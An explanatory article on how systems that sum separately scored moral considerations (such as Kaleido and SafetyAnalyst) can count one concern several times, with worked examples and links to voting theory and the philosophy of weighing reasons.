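# Double counting of overlapping moral considerations when scores are added into a verdict

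## How scored considerations are added into a moral verdict

Double counting is the error of giving one concern extra weight because it appears under several names on a list of reasons. It can happen whenever somebody judges an action by listing the reasons for and against it, scoring each one and adding up the scores. Cost-benefit analysts have long worked this way. Since 2023, researchers have built systems that do the same for moral questions using language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to write and answer in ordinary language), and the model usually writes the list itself. Ordinary moral vocabulary has many near-synonyms, so for a man who reads his sister's diary, a model might list a value of privacy, a right to privacy and a duty of confidentiality, and the sum would include all three.

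A model reads a short description of an action and lists the considerations that count for or against it, whether they are labelled values, rights or duties. It gives each consideration a relevance score from 0 to 1, which measures how much the consideration bears on the situation, and a valence score, which is positive if the consideration supports the action and negative if it opposes it. The clearer the direction, the further the valence is from zero. A consideration's contribution is its relevance multiplied by its valence. An additive verdict is a judgment that someone derives from the sum of the contributions. In the simplest version, the action is right if the sum is above zero and wrong if it is below.

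### The formula in Value Kaleidoscope

Kaleido is the most explicit example of this. Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built it in *Value Kaleidoscope* to model the variety of human values, and they sort considerations into values, duties and rights. Values are goods or ideals that people pursue or cherish, such as happiness or justice. Duties are moral obligations to other people or to society. Rights are entitlements or claims against others. One moral point can often take all three forms. For "stealing candy from a baby", Kaleido's output includes respect for others' property as a value, a duty to respect others' property, and the baby's right to have its property respected.

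For training data, the researchers took 31,000 situations that people had typed into the public demo of an earlier system and had GPT-4 write the values, rights and duties that bear on each. The resulting dataset, ValuePrism, has 218,000 items, about seven per situation, each with an explanation and a label for its direction. (The clinical instrument of the same name in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) is unrelated.) Three annotators checked a tenth of the data and unanimously approved 91% of the items and 87% of the direction labels.

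Kaleido itself is a model of 3 billion parameters in its standard version, small by present standards. It learned four tasks from ValuePrism: to generate considerations, to say whether a consideration is relevant, to say whether it supports or opposes the action or could do either, and to explain the connection. For a new action it generates 100 candidates, drops those with low relevance, filters out near-repeats and ends up with about eight. The sum is then

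V(a) = Σ R(v | a) × V(v | a)

where *a* is the action, *v* runs over the considerations left on the list, R(v | a) is the relevance of a consideration to the action and V(v | a) is its valence. Sorensen and colleagues present this as an easy extension of a system whose main purpose is to display diverse values, and they do not offer it as a finished moral judge.

Relevance serves as a weight in the sum, but a high score is closer to "GPT-4 would probably have listed this" than to "this matters a great deal", because Kaleido learned relevance by telling the items GPT-4 had written for a situation from items written for other situations. The researchers acknowledge this. They also compared the scores with the share of people who found each of 700 items relevant, and found a weak positive correlation of between 0.25 and 0.31, depending on the size of the model. Valence is similarly limited.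 It is calculated from the probabilities the model gives to the labels, so it measures how clear the direction is and doesn't separately measure how serious the matter is. For example, a trivial theft and a ruinous one could both score near the maximum against respect for property.

The model scores each consideration by itself, which is the feature that matters most for double counting. The input to the relevance task is the situation and one value, right or duty, without the rest of the list. Autonomy therefore gets the same relevance score whether or not a right to self-determination is also on the list, and neither the multiplication nor the addition lowers it afterwards.

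### How accurate the sums were

Sorensen and colleagues tested the sums on four sets of moral acceptability judgments from the Commonsense Norm Bank. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, describe the bank's 1.7 million judgments as coming mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. "Accuracy" here means agreement with those crowdworkers. Kaleido was not trained on the bank's verdicts. The table shows the percentage of Kaleido's verdicts that matched, alongside results for a baseline that always gives the most common answer and for Delphi, a larger model that was trained directly on the Norm Bank's verdicts and does not list or sum considerations.

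| Test set | Kaleido's sum | Sum after calibration | Most common answer | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames (online speech, some of it hateful) | 64.4 | 69.3 | 63.1 | 82.9 |
| ETHICS (clear-cut moral situations) | 77.9 | 78.0 | 51.6 | 86.2 |
| Moral Stories (short narratives) | 75.4 | 76.2 | 50.0 | 86.5 |
| Social Chemistry (everyday situations) | 48.2 | 63.0 | 46.7 | 78.0 |

The sums did well on two sets and hardly beat the baseline on the other two. ETHICS and Moral Stories have no neutral answer, so the researchers set the "either" class to zero there and the system only had to get the direction right. The other two sets have three possible answers. The calibration in the table is a small regression that the researchers fitted to the system's outputs, and it raised the result on Social Chemistry by almost 15 points. Much of the shortfall there seems to come from where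 the system drew the lines between good, neutral and bad, since the same scores produced better verdicts once the lines moved.

Delphi's lead is harder to interpret because Delphi was trained on this crowd's verdicts. That training alone makes a large difference. On a different test, with held-out items from the whole Norm Bank, Jiang and colleagues report 92.8% accuracy for Delphi and 79.5% for GPT-4. The gap in the table is therefore weak evidence against adding scores. It is not evidence for or against double counting, because a single accuracy figure combines mistakes in listing the considerations, scoring them and adding the scores.

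When a situation's total was spread evenly among the classes, an independent dataset was also more likely to mark the situation as ambiguous or controversial. The sums can therefore help identify contested cases even when nobody wants a verdict, although items that restate the same concern would presumably make those cases look more settled than they are.

### Systems that add moral scores now

Kaleido's figures date from 2023. The closest later system that reaches a verdict by adding scores is *SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which decides whether a chatbot would do harm by complying with a request. A model lists everyone the answer might affect, the actions that might harm or benefit each of them, and the effects of each action. Each effect is labelled for likelihood, extent and immediacy. The system multiplies the weights for those labels by a weight for the type of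 action, then adds the products over all effects, counting benefits as negative harm. The researchers fitted the system's 28 adjustable numbers to 500 requests already labelled safe or unsafe. Averaged over public benchmarks, it reached an F1 score of 0.81, while earlier systems stayed below 0.72. F1 combines how many unsafe requests a system catches with how often its alarms are right, and a perfect score is 1.

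SafetyAnalyst fixes one weakness of the Kaleido sum by giving severity its own weight, but it also makes the list much longer. The models listed more than ten stakeholders per request on average, with three to ten actions for each stakeholder and three to seven effects for each action, or about ninety effects at the low end. Many of these will be separate harms to separate people, and the sum should include them all. But the model can also describe one harm under two action types, in which case the sum counts that harm twice.

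Other recent work adds up scores on moral criteria to grade reasoning, so a response can score well whichever course of action it recommends. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark by Chiu and colleagues, has 1,000 moral scenarios, each with a rubric listing criteria for a good answer. Experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria and weighted them from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is a weighted sum divided by the total weight. The designers instructed the experts to have "no overlap among different criteria", so they evidently saw that a weighted sum needs this.

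Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, later used such a sum to train models rather than grade them. Their reward was the weighted share of desirable *MoReBench* criteria that a response meets, minus the weighted share of undesirable ones it triggers. With the best training method, scores rose from 0.37 to 0.67 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.44 to 0.69 for Llama 3.1 8B. In training, when two criteria overlap by stating the same point, a model is rewarded twice for making it, which pushes the model to make that point at the expense of others.

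Coverage no longer looks like the main obstacle when current models do the first step, writing the list of considerations. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had models write rubrics, as the *MoReBench* experts had done. On 100 cases, rubrics by three frontier models captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of the content of the human ones. In a second comparison with eleven models, on cases the researchers had picked to favour the human rubrics, items found only in the models' rubrics outnumbered items found only in the human ones by 2.26 to 1. However, a longer list leaves more room for two items to duplicate each other.

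Some systems use moral weights without adding them. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), the prompt includes a profile of 60 moral values, each with an importance between 0 and 1, and the model judges directly whether someone's behaviour is acceptable. Any weighing happens inside the model, so there is no total to check.

*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' unaided moral judgments behave like sums. Ten frontier models compared pairs of people and chose who was morally better, with one act describing each person in one round and two acts in another. The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings. Adding the ratings of two single acts explained 73% of the variation in the ratings of people with both acts, so adding is a fair first approximation to how these models judge. But the departures from the sums were systematic.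 In every model, a person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong outranked a person with two minor virtues, by 35 points on average, although the sums were nearly equal. The two acts always came from different moral domains, such as care and loyalty, so the departures probably have a cause other than overlap.

### A worked example

Sorensen and colleagues favor adding the scores for two reasons. The sum is interpretable, because anyone can inspect what each consideration contributed to the outcome. It is also steerable, because a user who does not want a value to count can set its weight to zero. Both are advantages over a model that returns only a verdict, but overlap between considerations can interfere with them.

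A doctor withholds a terminal diagnosis from a competent adult patient to spare him distress. Suppose a model lists five considerations with the invented scores below. Each score is a single signed number, a simplification of the 2023 system, whose valence has three classes (supports, opposes, either).

| Consideration | Relevance | Valence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (value) | 0.90 | −0.80 | −0.720 |
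| Right to self-determination | 0.80 | −0.90 | −0.720 |
| Duty of respect | 0.75 | −0.80 | −0.600 |
| Emotional well-being (value) | 0.95 | +0.90 | +0.855 |
| Duty of compassion | 0.60 | +0.70 | +0.420 |
| **Total** | | | **−0.765** |

The considerations against withholding the diagnosis add up to −2.04, and those in favor add up to +1.275. The total is −0.765, so the verdict on withholding it is "wrong".

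The largest contribution, emotional well-being, favours the doctor, but three opposing items of nearly the same size together outweigh it. A reader who inspects the contributions can see this and ask whether the three items are separate reasons or one reason counted three times.

Setting one item to zero may not remove a concern from the verdict, because other items may express the same concern. Suppose a user wants a verdict that gives no weight to the patient's autonomy and sets that item to zero. The total moves to −0.045, and the verdict is still "wrong". If the right to self-determination and the duty of respect express the same concern as autonomy, most of what the user meant to remove is still in the sum. To remove it, the user would have to know which other items express that concern, and the scores do not contain that information.

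### Overlap and double counting

Two considerations overlap if they share some or all of what makes each of them matter. In the doctor's case, autonomy, self-determination and respect may all matter because the patient is entitled to decide how to spend the rest of his life. Whether they do takes some argument, but if they do, the three overlap whether or not anyone scores them. A member of a hospital ethics committee can still appeal to all three in one speech, to bring out different sides of the matter, without making a mistake.

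Double counting is the error of adding the shared part of overlapping considerations to a total more than once. It happens only when the method of combining the considerations doesn't correct for the overlap, as when each is scored separately and the scores are simply added.

Double counting does not always change the verdict. In the case of the baby's candy, Kaleido listed seven considerations, three of them about respect for property. A fourth, justice, came with the explanation that the theft disregards the baby's right to its belongings. All seven oppose the theft, so the repeats make the total more negative without changing its sign. The doctor's case has reasons on both sides, so the verdict can depend on how much the repeats add.

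The second item can still carry some weight beyond the overlap. The duty of respect may also forbid the doctor to treat a grown man like a child, and he could object to that even if none of his decisions depended on the diagnosis. That objection belongs in the sum once, and removing the whole item would leave it out.

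## Measuring how far repetition moves a verdict

Let S be the total support for an action and c the strength of the one concern against it, where strength means the size of a contribution without its sign. If the list contains k statements of that concern and the model scores them all alike, the total is

V = S − kc

and it turns negative once k exceeds S/c. In the doctor's case the support comes to 1.275 and the strongest of the three autonomy items to 0.72, so S/c is 1.77. The verdict is therefore "right" with one statement of the concern and "wrong" with two.

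| Items against withholding the diagnosis | Total | Total ÷ number of items | Total ÷ total relevance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | +0.555 | +0.185 | +0.227 | right |
| Autonomy, self-determination | −0.165 | −0.041 | −0.051 | wrong |
| Autonomy, self-determination, respect | −0.765 | −0.153 | −0.191 | wrong |

The higher the ratio, the more repetition it takes to change the verdict. At S/c = 5, the verdict changes only with the sixth statement. Machine-written lists can repeat a consideration that often. *ARCO* (2026), a study of rubrics for multi-step agents, shows one rubric with seven identical criteria and another with seven rewordings of a single theme. The researchers picked these as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, but seven statements would change the verdict at any ratio below seven.

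The total moves from −0.765 to +0.555 if the three items are counted as one concern. The arithmetic can't settle whether they are one concern, and it doesn't show that the doctor is right to withhold the diagnosis. The supporting items may overlap too. If compassion matters here only because of the patient's distress, the support falls to 0.855 and the total with one autonomy item falls to +0.135. The score of 0.72 may also be too low for autonomy, because valence does not measure how serious a matter is, so a list that repeats autonomy could reach the correct verdict by accident.

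*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) treats repetition as useful information. A model writes criteria from several assigned roles, and the system deletes only exact duplicates. The paper argues that when several roles independently arrive at similar criteria, their agreement can signal importance, and merging the criteria would weaken that signal. This is reasonable if the roles are independent. The argument is much weaker for a list that one model writes for one situation, where three names for autonomy may only reflect the model's vocabulary.

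### Partial overlap

Most overlapping considerations share only part of their weight. For two items on the same side with strengths a and b and a shared part o, the correct total is

a + b − o

The plain sum, a + b, is too high by o. This error is zero when the items share nothing and reaches the strength of the weaker item when that item lies wholly inside the other. With a third item of strength d, the corrected total is a + b + d, minus the overlap of each pair, plus whatever all three share, because the subtractions remove that shared part once too often.

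Suppose autonomy already covers all of self-determination and 0.45 of the 0.60 scored for the duty of respect. The remaining 0.15 is for the patient's separate objection to the doctor's condescension. The case against withholding the diagnosis is then 0.72 for autonomy plus 0.15 for respect, or 0.87, and the total is +0.405. The plain sum for that case was 2.04, which is 1.17 too high.

A rough estimate of o is enough to tell whether repetition changes the verdict. The doctor's list totals −0.765, so the verdict reverses if more than 0.765 of the opposition is repetition. Self-determination and respect together contribute 1.32 of the opposition, so a reader only has to judge whether more than 58% of that repeats the autonomy item.

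The formula assumes that an item's strength is the sum of the strengths of its parts, and that the shared part has the same strength in both items. Scores from a model that rates each item separately may not meet these assumptions, so in practice o is an estimate.

Two items can point the same way across many cases without sharing any content, so how often they agree is not a reliable estimate of o. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, predicted whether a response met one criterion of a rubric from its results on the others. Averaged over four datasets, the predictions scored 65.8% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Good responses tend to meet many criteria, which is enough to make the results correlate. Similarly, cruelty and dishonesty may count against many of the same actions and still be separate concerns.

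### Averaging does not remove the error

Dividing the total by the number of items makes cases with lists of different lengths comparable, but a repeated concern keeps its extra share of the average. As more copies of the autonomy item are added, the average approaches −0.72, the score of that item alone. Averaging also leaves the sign of the total unchanged, because the divisor is positive. In the table above, the full list averages −0.153, or −0.191 when the total is divided by total relevance instead.

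Double counting can also affect comparisons between two answers. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a rubric with equal weights that add up to 1, so the score is an average. One answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours. The other is less informative but scores higher because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. Averaging doesn't change the order, because it divides both totals by the same number of criteria.

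Averaging each side separately limits the effect of repetition, since three statements of one concern then count about as much as one. But it has a worse fault, because a side's average can rise when it loses a reason, so the average doesn't measure the strength of the case. In the doctor's case, the supporting items average 0.638 and the opposing items 0.680, so the verdict is still narrowly "wrong". Deleting compassion, a reason in the doctor's favour, raises the supporting average to 0.855 and changes the verdict to "right".

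### When repetition is harmless, and which concerns gain

Repetition often doesn't change the verdict. Let S and O be the support and opposition with each concern counted once, and suppose repetition multiplies S by f and O by g. The total with repetition is fS − gO, which is positive when S/O is above g/f. The correct total, S − O, is positive when S/O is above 1. The two verdicts therefore differ only when S/O lies between 1 and g/f.

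If repetition inflates both sides by the same proportion, g/f is 1 and the verdict doesn't change. It also stays the same in a lopsided case, such as the theft of the baby's candy. In the doctor's case, if the two supporting items are separate reasons and the opposing items are a single reason, g/f is 2.04/0.72 = 2.83. The ratio S/O is 1.77, which is within the range where the verdicts differ.

Repetition does not always favour the side with more items. In an example that Sorensen and colleagues published from their training data, a man drives 50 mph over the speed limit to get his wife to a hospital. GPT-4 wrote three considerations in favour (well-being, a right to healthcare and a duty to protect one's family) and five against. Of the five, three concern other people's safety and two concern obedience to the law. If all three supporting items restate the wife's need for care, the list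 counts that need three times, safety three times and the law only twice.

We can assign invented strengths of 0.9 to her care, 0.5 to safety and 0.5 to the law. Counting each once gives 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the drive is wrong. The list counts care and safety three times each and the law twice, which gives 2.7 − 1.5 − 1.0 = +0.2, so the drive is right. The side for the drive gained, despite having fewer entries, because all its entries repeat a single consideration.

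Over many cases, concerns with many names in everyday language gain the most, because a model has more ways to list them again. Sorensen and colleagues grouped similar entries in ValuePrism, and the largest group, about duties to promote or protect welfare, had 177 members. Safety had 158, respect for autonomy 87 and the right to property 81. These are probably counts of distinct wordings, since autonomy is common in the dataset of 218,000 items and would occur more than 87 times. They don't measure how many of those wordings appear in a single list.

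Concerns vary most in wording when they are phrased as duties. ValuePrism has about 12,800 different duties among 71,600 duty entries, compared with 4,200 different values among 97,700 value entries. A concern with one usual name, such as punctuality, has far fewer chances to enter a list twice, so it gets less weight in the sum for reasons unrelated to morality.

### Effects on confidence

Repetition can also distort how sure a system seems. Sorensen and colleagues picked out disputed cases using the entropy of Kaleido's summed output, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. With two possible answers, entropy is 1 bit for an even split and 0 when one answer has all the probability. They tested this measure on 1,367 scenarios from the MoralChoice dataset, about half of them labelled highly ambiguous, and on Social Chemistry, where "controversial" meant that fewer than half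 of people would probably agree with a judgment.

They did not test how repeated items affect this signal, so the figures here are inferred from the formula. The calculation leaves out Kaleido's third class, "either", and treats each side's share of the total strength as a probability. If each side of a dispute has one concern of equal strength, the entropy is 1 bit. It falls to 0.81 if the list states one concern three times and the other once, and to 0.65 if it states the first concern five times, so the case looks more settled even though no new reason has been added.

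Repetition on the weaker side first raises the entropy, then lowers it. With one autonomy item, the doctor's case has an entropy of 0.94 bits. A second item brings the sides close to balance and raises the entropy to almost exactly 1, and a third lowers it to 0.96. With six autonomy items at 0.72 each, the entropy would be 0.77. A system that refers high-entropy cases to a human would thus be most likely to refer this one just as the verdict changes, but its confidence in the changed verdict would rise with further repetition.

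Language models show a related pattern when they judge facts. *GraphEcho* (2026) gave models redundant paths that all led back to one source. When the evidence conflicted, redundant supporting paths raised the probability that Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini gave to the claim but didn't change how often they answered "support". A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, shifted its answers as well. Counting only changed verdicts would miss the effect on the first two models.

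### Cloned candidates in elections

Voting theory has a similar problem with near-identical candidates, and in 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed that they should not change the outcome of an election. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) defines two candidates as clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. Deleting one clone should not change the result for any non-clone, and if either clone had won, the remaining one should win. According to *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022), the aim is to keep candidates from influencing an election by nominating others who resemble them or their opponents. According to *Cloning in Elections* (2014), only the single transferable vote passed among the well-known rules Tideman examined, and he devised another rule, ranked pairs, to do better.

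The matching requirement for a moral list is that restating an item should not change the verdict. The plain sum fails this requirement, and the voting rules that pass Tideman's test can't readily replace it, because considerations are more like voters than candidates. In the doctor's case, the candidates are the two actions, withholding the diagnosis and disclosing it. Copying a consideration is like giving a voter a second ballot, and these rules would count that ballot too.

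Under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first choices wins, two similar candidates split their supporters and may both lose, whereas two similar considerations add their scores and gain influence over the verdict. Voting theorists can also identify clones from the ballots alone, without asking why voters find two candidates similar. Considerations have no ballots, so somebody has to judge what the items mean.

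Perfect clones are rare in large electorates. Delemazure found none in 1,070 sets of ballots from Scottish local elections, although parties often ran several candidates. He also proved that with four or more candidates, none of the three main clone-proof rules keeps its guarantee in general once even a small share of voters ranks the pair apart. The rules did better in practice. Where at least 80% of the Scottish voters ranked two candidates together, deleting one left the outcome unchanged for 94% of pairs under instant runoff and ranked pairs, and for 84% under plurality. A repair for moral lists could likewise handle exact duplicates perfectly and still go wrong on near-duplicates, which are more common.

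### Testing with planted duplicates

No published study seems to have added duplicates to a moral scorer's list of considerations and counted how many verdicts changed. The closest is *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers introduced known defects into 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and command-line tasks. To test redundancy, they picked half the criteria at random and had a model write a paraphrase of each that a response would pass or fail together with the original. On 15 of the tasks, they also tried duplicating 25% and 75% of the criteria.

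They then computed 17 measures of rubric quality. One, based on the similarity of the criteria's wording, responded to planted redundancy and to no other planted defect, which is good evidence that a program can detect close paraphrases. But the researchers did not grade responses with the clean and altered rubrics, so the study doesn't show how far duplicates move a score.

Tests of moral judgment usually change the scenario and let the model supply its own reasons. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), for example, adds a sentence in which the narrator reports that friends agree, without changing the events. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) is more relevant to repetition. People's judgments hardly moved when a new detail repeated a moral point that the scenario already made, such as emotional detail in a life-and-death crisis, whereas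 models' judgments often shifted a good deal. This is a reason to suspect that models overreact to restatements, though the test used scenarios rather than scored lists of considerations.

Research on factual evidence has gone further. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models heavily discount exact repetitions. A model that reads a whole list before judging may therefore correct for some repeats, which a sum of separately scored items cannot do. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) compares several remedies on the same scale, including keeping one report per source and discounting reports by their overlap. It also found that an instruction can reduce the weight a model gives to evidence that is not a copy. A test of a remedy should therefore check that new reasons still count and that duplicates don't.

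For a moral scorer, the test could consist of four edits, made before and after any repair:

| Edit | Example from the doctor's case | Correct effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Add a paraphrase of an item | "Personal independence" beside autonomy | None |
| Split an item in two | Emotional well-being becomes "peace of mind" and "freedom from fear" | None |
| Restate a value as a right and keep both | "Right to make one's own medical decisions" beside autonomy | None |
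| Add an unrelated reason, as a control | The patient's wife needs time to arrange their finances | Moves by the new item's full contribution |

Splitting a consideration in two is a hard test for a scorer like Kaleido. Each half may support or oppose the act as clearly as the whole and score nearly as high, so the total may count that concern almost twice. Restating a value as a right tests something else, because Kaleido's filter for near-repeats compares an item only with others of the same type and would not remove the right. The value and the right can even fall on opposite sides. For a driver who honks ten times at someone who cut him off, Kaleido listed safety as a value that supports the honking and a right to safety that opposes it. The two items partly cancel, so the sum may count the concern less than once.

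Two results are worth recording for each edit, the share of cases in which the verdict changes and the change in the total divided by the strength of the original item. For an added paraphrase, a ratio near 1 means the copy counted in full, and a ratio near 0 means the repair worked. It also helps to score the unchanged list twice to see how much the total moves without an edit.

Changed verdicts should be counted separately for additions to the winning and losing sides, since only a copy on the losing side can reverse the sign. The doctor's full list totals −0.765. A single paraphrase of emotional well-being, with the same score of 0.855, is enough to raise the total to +0.09 and return the verdict to "right".

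## Deciding whether two considerations count once or twice

The formula for partial overlap needs a value for the part that two considerations share, which the scores don't provide. Somebody has to judge, for example, whether a patient's autonomy and his right to self-determination are one reason or two. Philosophers who study reasons for action have debated this in general terms. They treat a reason as a fact that counts for or against an act with some weight, and ask how the weights of several reasons combine.

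### Simple addition and its counterexamples

The simplest view is that the weights always add up. Nair's *How Do Reasons Accrue?* gives a case that favours this view. A movie theater and a restaurant lie on the far side of a bridge with a $25 toll. The movie is a reason of strength 20 to cross and the restaurant is a reason of strength 15, so neither is worth the toll alone. Together they have a strength of 35, so the trip is worth making. A method that compared only the strongest reason on each side would wrongly conclude that it isn't.

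According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, philosophers universally reject simple addition as a general rule for combining reasons because of two kinds of counterexample. In one, from the philosopher John Horty, heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but rain makes the heat easier to bear. If heat alone counts 10 against running and rain alone counts 8, the two together might count only 5, whereas simple addition gives 18.

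In the other counterexample, someone is about to shoot a man called Vic. The shot would cause Vic pain, and it would cause him severe pain. Each fact is a reason not to shoot, but the case against shooting is not the sum of the two, because counting the severe pain already counts the pain.

Most philosophers answer the running case by pointing out that heat and rain matter only because they make a run miserable. The misery is the fundamental reason, meaning its weight doesn't come from another reason, and heat and rain are derivative. If only fundamental reasons go into the sum, the runner counts the misery of this particular run, which is 5, and the problem disappears.

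That answer doesn't carry over to Vic. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, points out that neither pain nor severe pain counts against the shooting only because the other does. Neither reason derives from the other, so a rule that adds all fundamental reasons would still count Vic's pain twice. A list of moral considerations can therefore go wrong by including an item that gets its weight from another, or by including a pair like "avoiding harm" and "avoiding serious harm", which share content although neither is the source of the other.

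### Derivative reasons

Nair's solution is to add reasons only when they are independent, and he proposes that the independent reasons are the non-derivative ones. This correctly predicts a new case. Suppose the movie and the restaurant's only seating are at the same time. Both are still reasons to cross the bridge, but together they are no stronger than either alone, because the traveller can't do both. The best the traveller can get for the $25 toll is a movie worth 20. Both reasons are derivative, since crossing is only a means to the movie or the meal, so they don't add. By contrast, if the traveller would enjoy the movie and has also promised a friend to see it, the enjoyment and the promise are both reasons to see it, and they do add.

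The more damaging of the two problems Nair raises for his own proposal is that it no longer explains the case he began with. When the movie and the dinner are at different times, they are still derivative reasons to cross the bridge, so a principle about non-derivative reasons doesn't imply that 20 and 15 add up to 35. He suggests adding non-derivative reasons for different acts when a person can do both. If one act makes the other harder, the reason for the second act could count in proportion to the chance of doing that act. With a 60% chance of reaching the restaurant after the movie, the total would be 20 + 0.6 × 15 = 29, still enough to justify the toll. A list of an action's benefits needs the same check, because a model can include several that no single way of acting would produce together.

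His other problem is that theories differ on which reasons are non-derivative, and some well-developed theories, such as confirmation theory, don't draw the distinction at all. Confirmation theory uses probability to measure how far evidence supports a belief. Suppose John and Bill avoid each other, each has a 20% chance of coming to a party, and there is a 1% chance that both will come. The chance that exactly one of them comes is then 38%. Learning that John is coming raises it to 95%, as does learning that Bill is coming, but learning both reduces it to zero. Confirmation theory gets these figures right without classifying either piece of news as derivative.

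A derivative reason can still have weight of its own. Cullity, in *Weighing Reasons*, a handbook chapter with the same title as the encyclopedia entry, imagines a man whose wife has gone into labour. He could explain driving her to hospital by saying that she is in labour, that the hospital is a safe place to give birth, or that she relies on him for transport. Each explanation is true, but adding the three weights would be a mistake. Cullity compares this to adding an arm's weight to that of the body it belongs to.

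Cullity also says that a derivative reason cannot be added to other reasons from the same source. This matters for machine-written lists because they may omit the source. In the doctor's case, autonomy, self-determination and respect might all derive from the patient's entitlement to decide how to spend the rest of his life, which is not on the list. A program that deleted every derivative item would then delete all three and leave nothing that counts against the doctor. The source has to count once even when only its derivatives are listed.

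### Load-bearing reasons

Maguire and Snedegar (2020), in *Normative metaphysics for accountants*, call a reason "load-bearing" if it is what actually contributes weight to an option. Other reasons are ways of drawing attention to it. They describe three patterns of overlap:

| Pattern | Example | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| The same fact in more or less detail | A treat will make a dog happy, and it will make her very happy | One |
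| Two ways of meeting one need | Pressing a button gives Bill two vaccines against the same disease, each fully effective | One |
| One fact that serves two ends | Going to the shop lets you buy doughnuts, which both you and your mother would enjoy | Two |

They would probably handle Vic's case differently from Tucker. In their dog example, one description of her happiness counts in its own right and the more and less detailed versions derive from it, though they leave it to moral theory to say which one. The two sides disagree about what "derivative" covers, but both count the pain once.

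The doughnut example shows the opposite error to double counting, which is counting two considerations as one. "Going to the shop lets you buy doughnuts" is a single item with two contributions, and we can tell because different facts would cancel them. If your mother calls to say that she doesn't want a doughnut, her part of the reason disappears and yours stays. Similarly, a model might list only "deception" against a doctor whose lie both betrays his patient's trust and spoils the patient's plans. Someone who checks a list for repeats should therefore also check for items that contain two concerns.

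A general rule that identifies the load-bearing reasons is harder to find. Maguire and Snedegar try the principle that preventing the suffering of a sentient being is a reason to act. This handles Bill's two vaccines, since both prevent the same suffering. But if the button vaccinates both Bill and Bob, the principle counts their protection as one contribution, which is plainly wrong. A version that mentions individuals separates Bill from Bob but fails when Bill gets vaccines against two different diseases. Each refinement corrects one mistake but risks making the principle so fine that it counts one concern as several.

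Tracing reasons back to values doesn't avoid the difficulty, because values overlap too. If a dog is happy, the fact that somebody is happy adds no further value to the world. Maguire and Snedegar reply that theorists may use intuitions about overlap to decide which principles are true, without being ad hoc. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it gives little help to someone checking a list of considerations, who would have to know which items overlap before choosing a principle.

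Daniel Fogal thinks that what we call a reason stands in for a cluster of relevant facts, of which a speaker usually cites one. On his view, how much reason there is to do something is more basic than how many reasons there are. Watkins (2025) opposes this ordering in *"Reason" En Masse*. Maguire and Snedegar object that Fogal doesn't explain why some facts belong to a cluster and others don't, and a person sorting the doctor's list would need that explanation.

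### Restricted Addition and the sceptics

Tucker's own principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Restricted Addition, puts the exclusion of overlap into the rule itself. It says that fundamental reasons add if they do not overlap and if all conditions and modifiers stay fixed. (Strictly, it covers only reasons for maximal options, roughly courses of action that leave no further detail to settle.)

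A condition is a fact that determines whether something else is a reason at all. For example, a promise normally gives a person a reason to keep it, but it may give none if the person was forced to make it. A modifier makes a reason stronger or weaker. For example, a stranger's need is a stronger reason for you to help if nobody else is around. Neither kind of fact adds weight by itself. In the doctor's case, the patient's competence is plausibly a condition, because it is part of why his autonomy counts against withholding the diagnosis. If a model listed "the patient is a competent adult" as a fourth item against the doctor, the sum would give separate weight to a fact that matters only through autonomy.

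Tucker compares overlapping reasons to overlapping parts of a phone. The top 60% and the bottom 60% share the middle 20%, so the whole phone weighs 60 + 60 − 20 = 100%. Likewise, the combined weight of two reasons is a + b − o, where o is the weight they share. Tucker also allows more than one correct way to divide up the reasons. Someone may list A, B and the combination of A and B, as long as they subtract the shared weight. Restricted Addition therefore permits overlapping reasons if the sum corrects for the overlap.

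A total can fall short of the plain sum even when the considerations don't overlap. In another of Tucker's examples, a benefit to Bert counts 10 when only he can benefit, and the same is true of Ernie, but benefiting both counts 18. Tucker says that the two benefits share nothing, since Bert's pleasure is no part of Ernie's, and that each reduces the weight of the other to 9. An overlap of 2 units would also give 18. The difference between the two accounts matters if someone then merges the benefits into one item, because that would hide the fact that two people benefit.

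Tucker attributes to Dalia Drai the objection that no case could count against the principle if its defender can always introduce a modifier, claiming that one reason has changed the weight of another. Tucker answers that a modifier has to work across many cases, so an invented one would soon give absurd results elsewhere. That is a reasonable constraint, but anyone using Restricted Addition to build a list must still do the hardest work of finding out which reasons are basic and which overlap. Tucker expects those answers to come from moral theory, not from the principle.

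Some philosophers think such cases show a problem with the idea of weighing reasons. John Hawthorne and Ofra Magidor describe a shopper who likes red things. The shopper has a reason to buy an item because it is red, and also because it is bright red, but doesn't have twice as much reason to buy it. They conclude that weighing is the wrong model. Michael Titelbaum also rejects talk of weighing, partly because the weights of reasons seem too unlike the weights of physical objects.

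Tucker, in *The Weight of Reasons*, replies that overlapping physical weights don't add either. A phone's weight already includes its processor's, so adding the two would count the processor twice. If a better counterexample turns up, his fallback is to give up additive aggregation and speak of how much reason there is for an act, without counting separate reasons.

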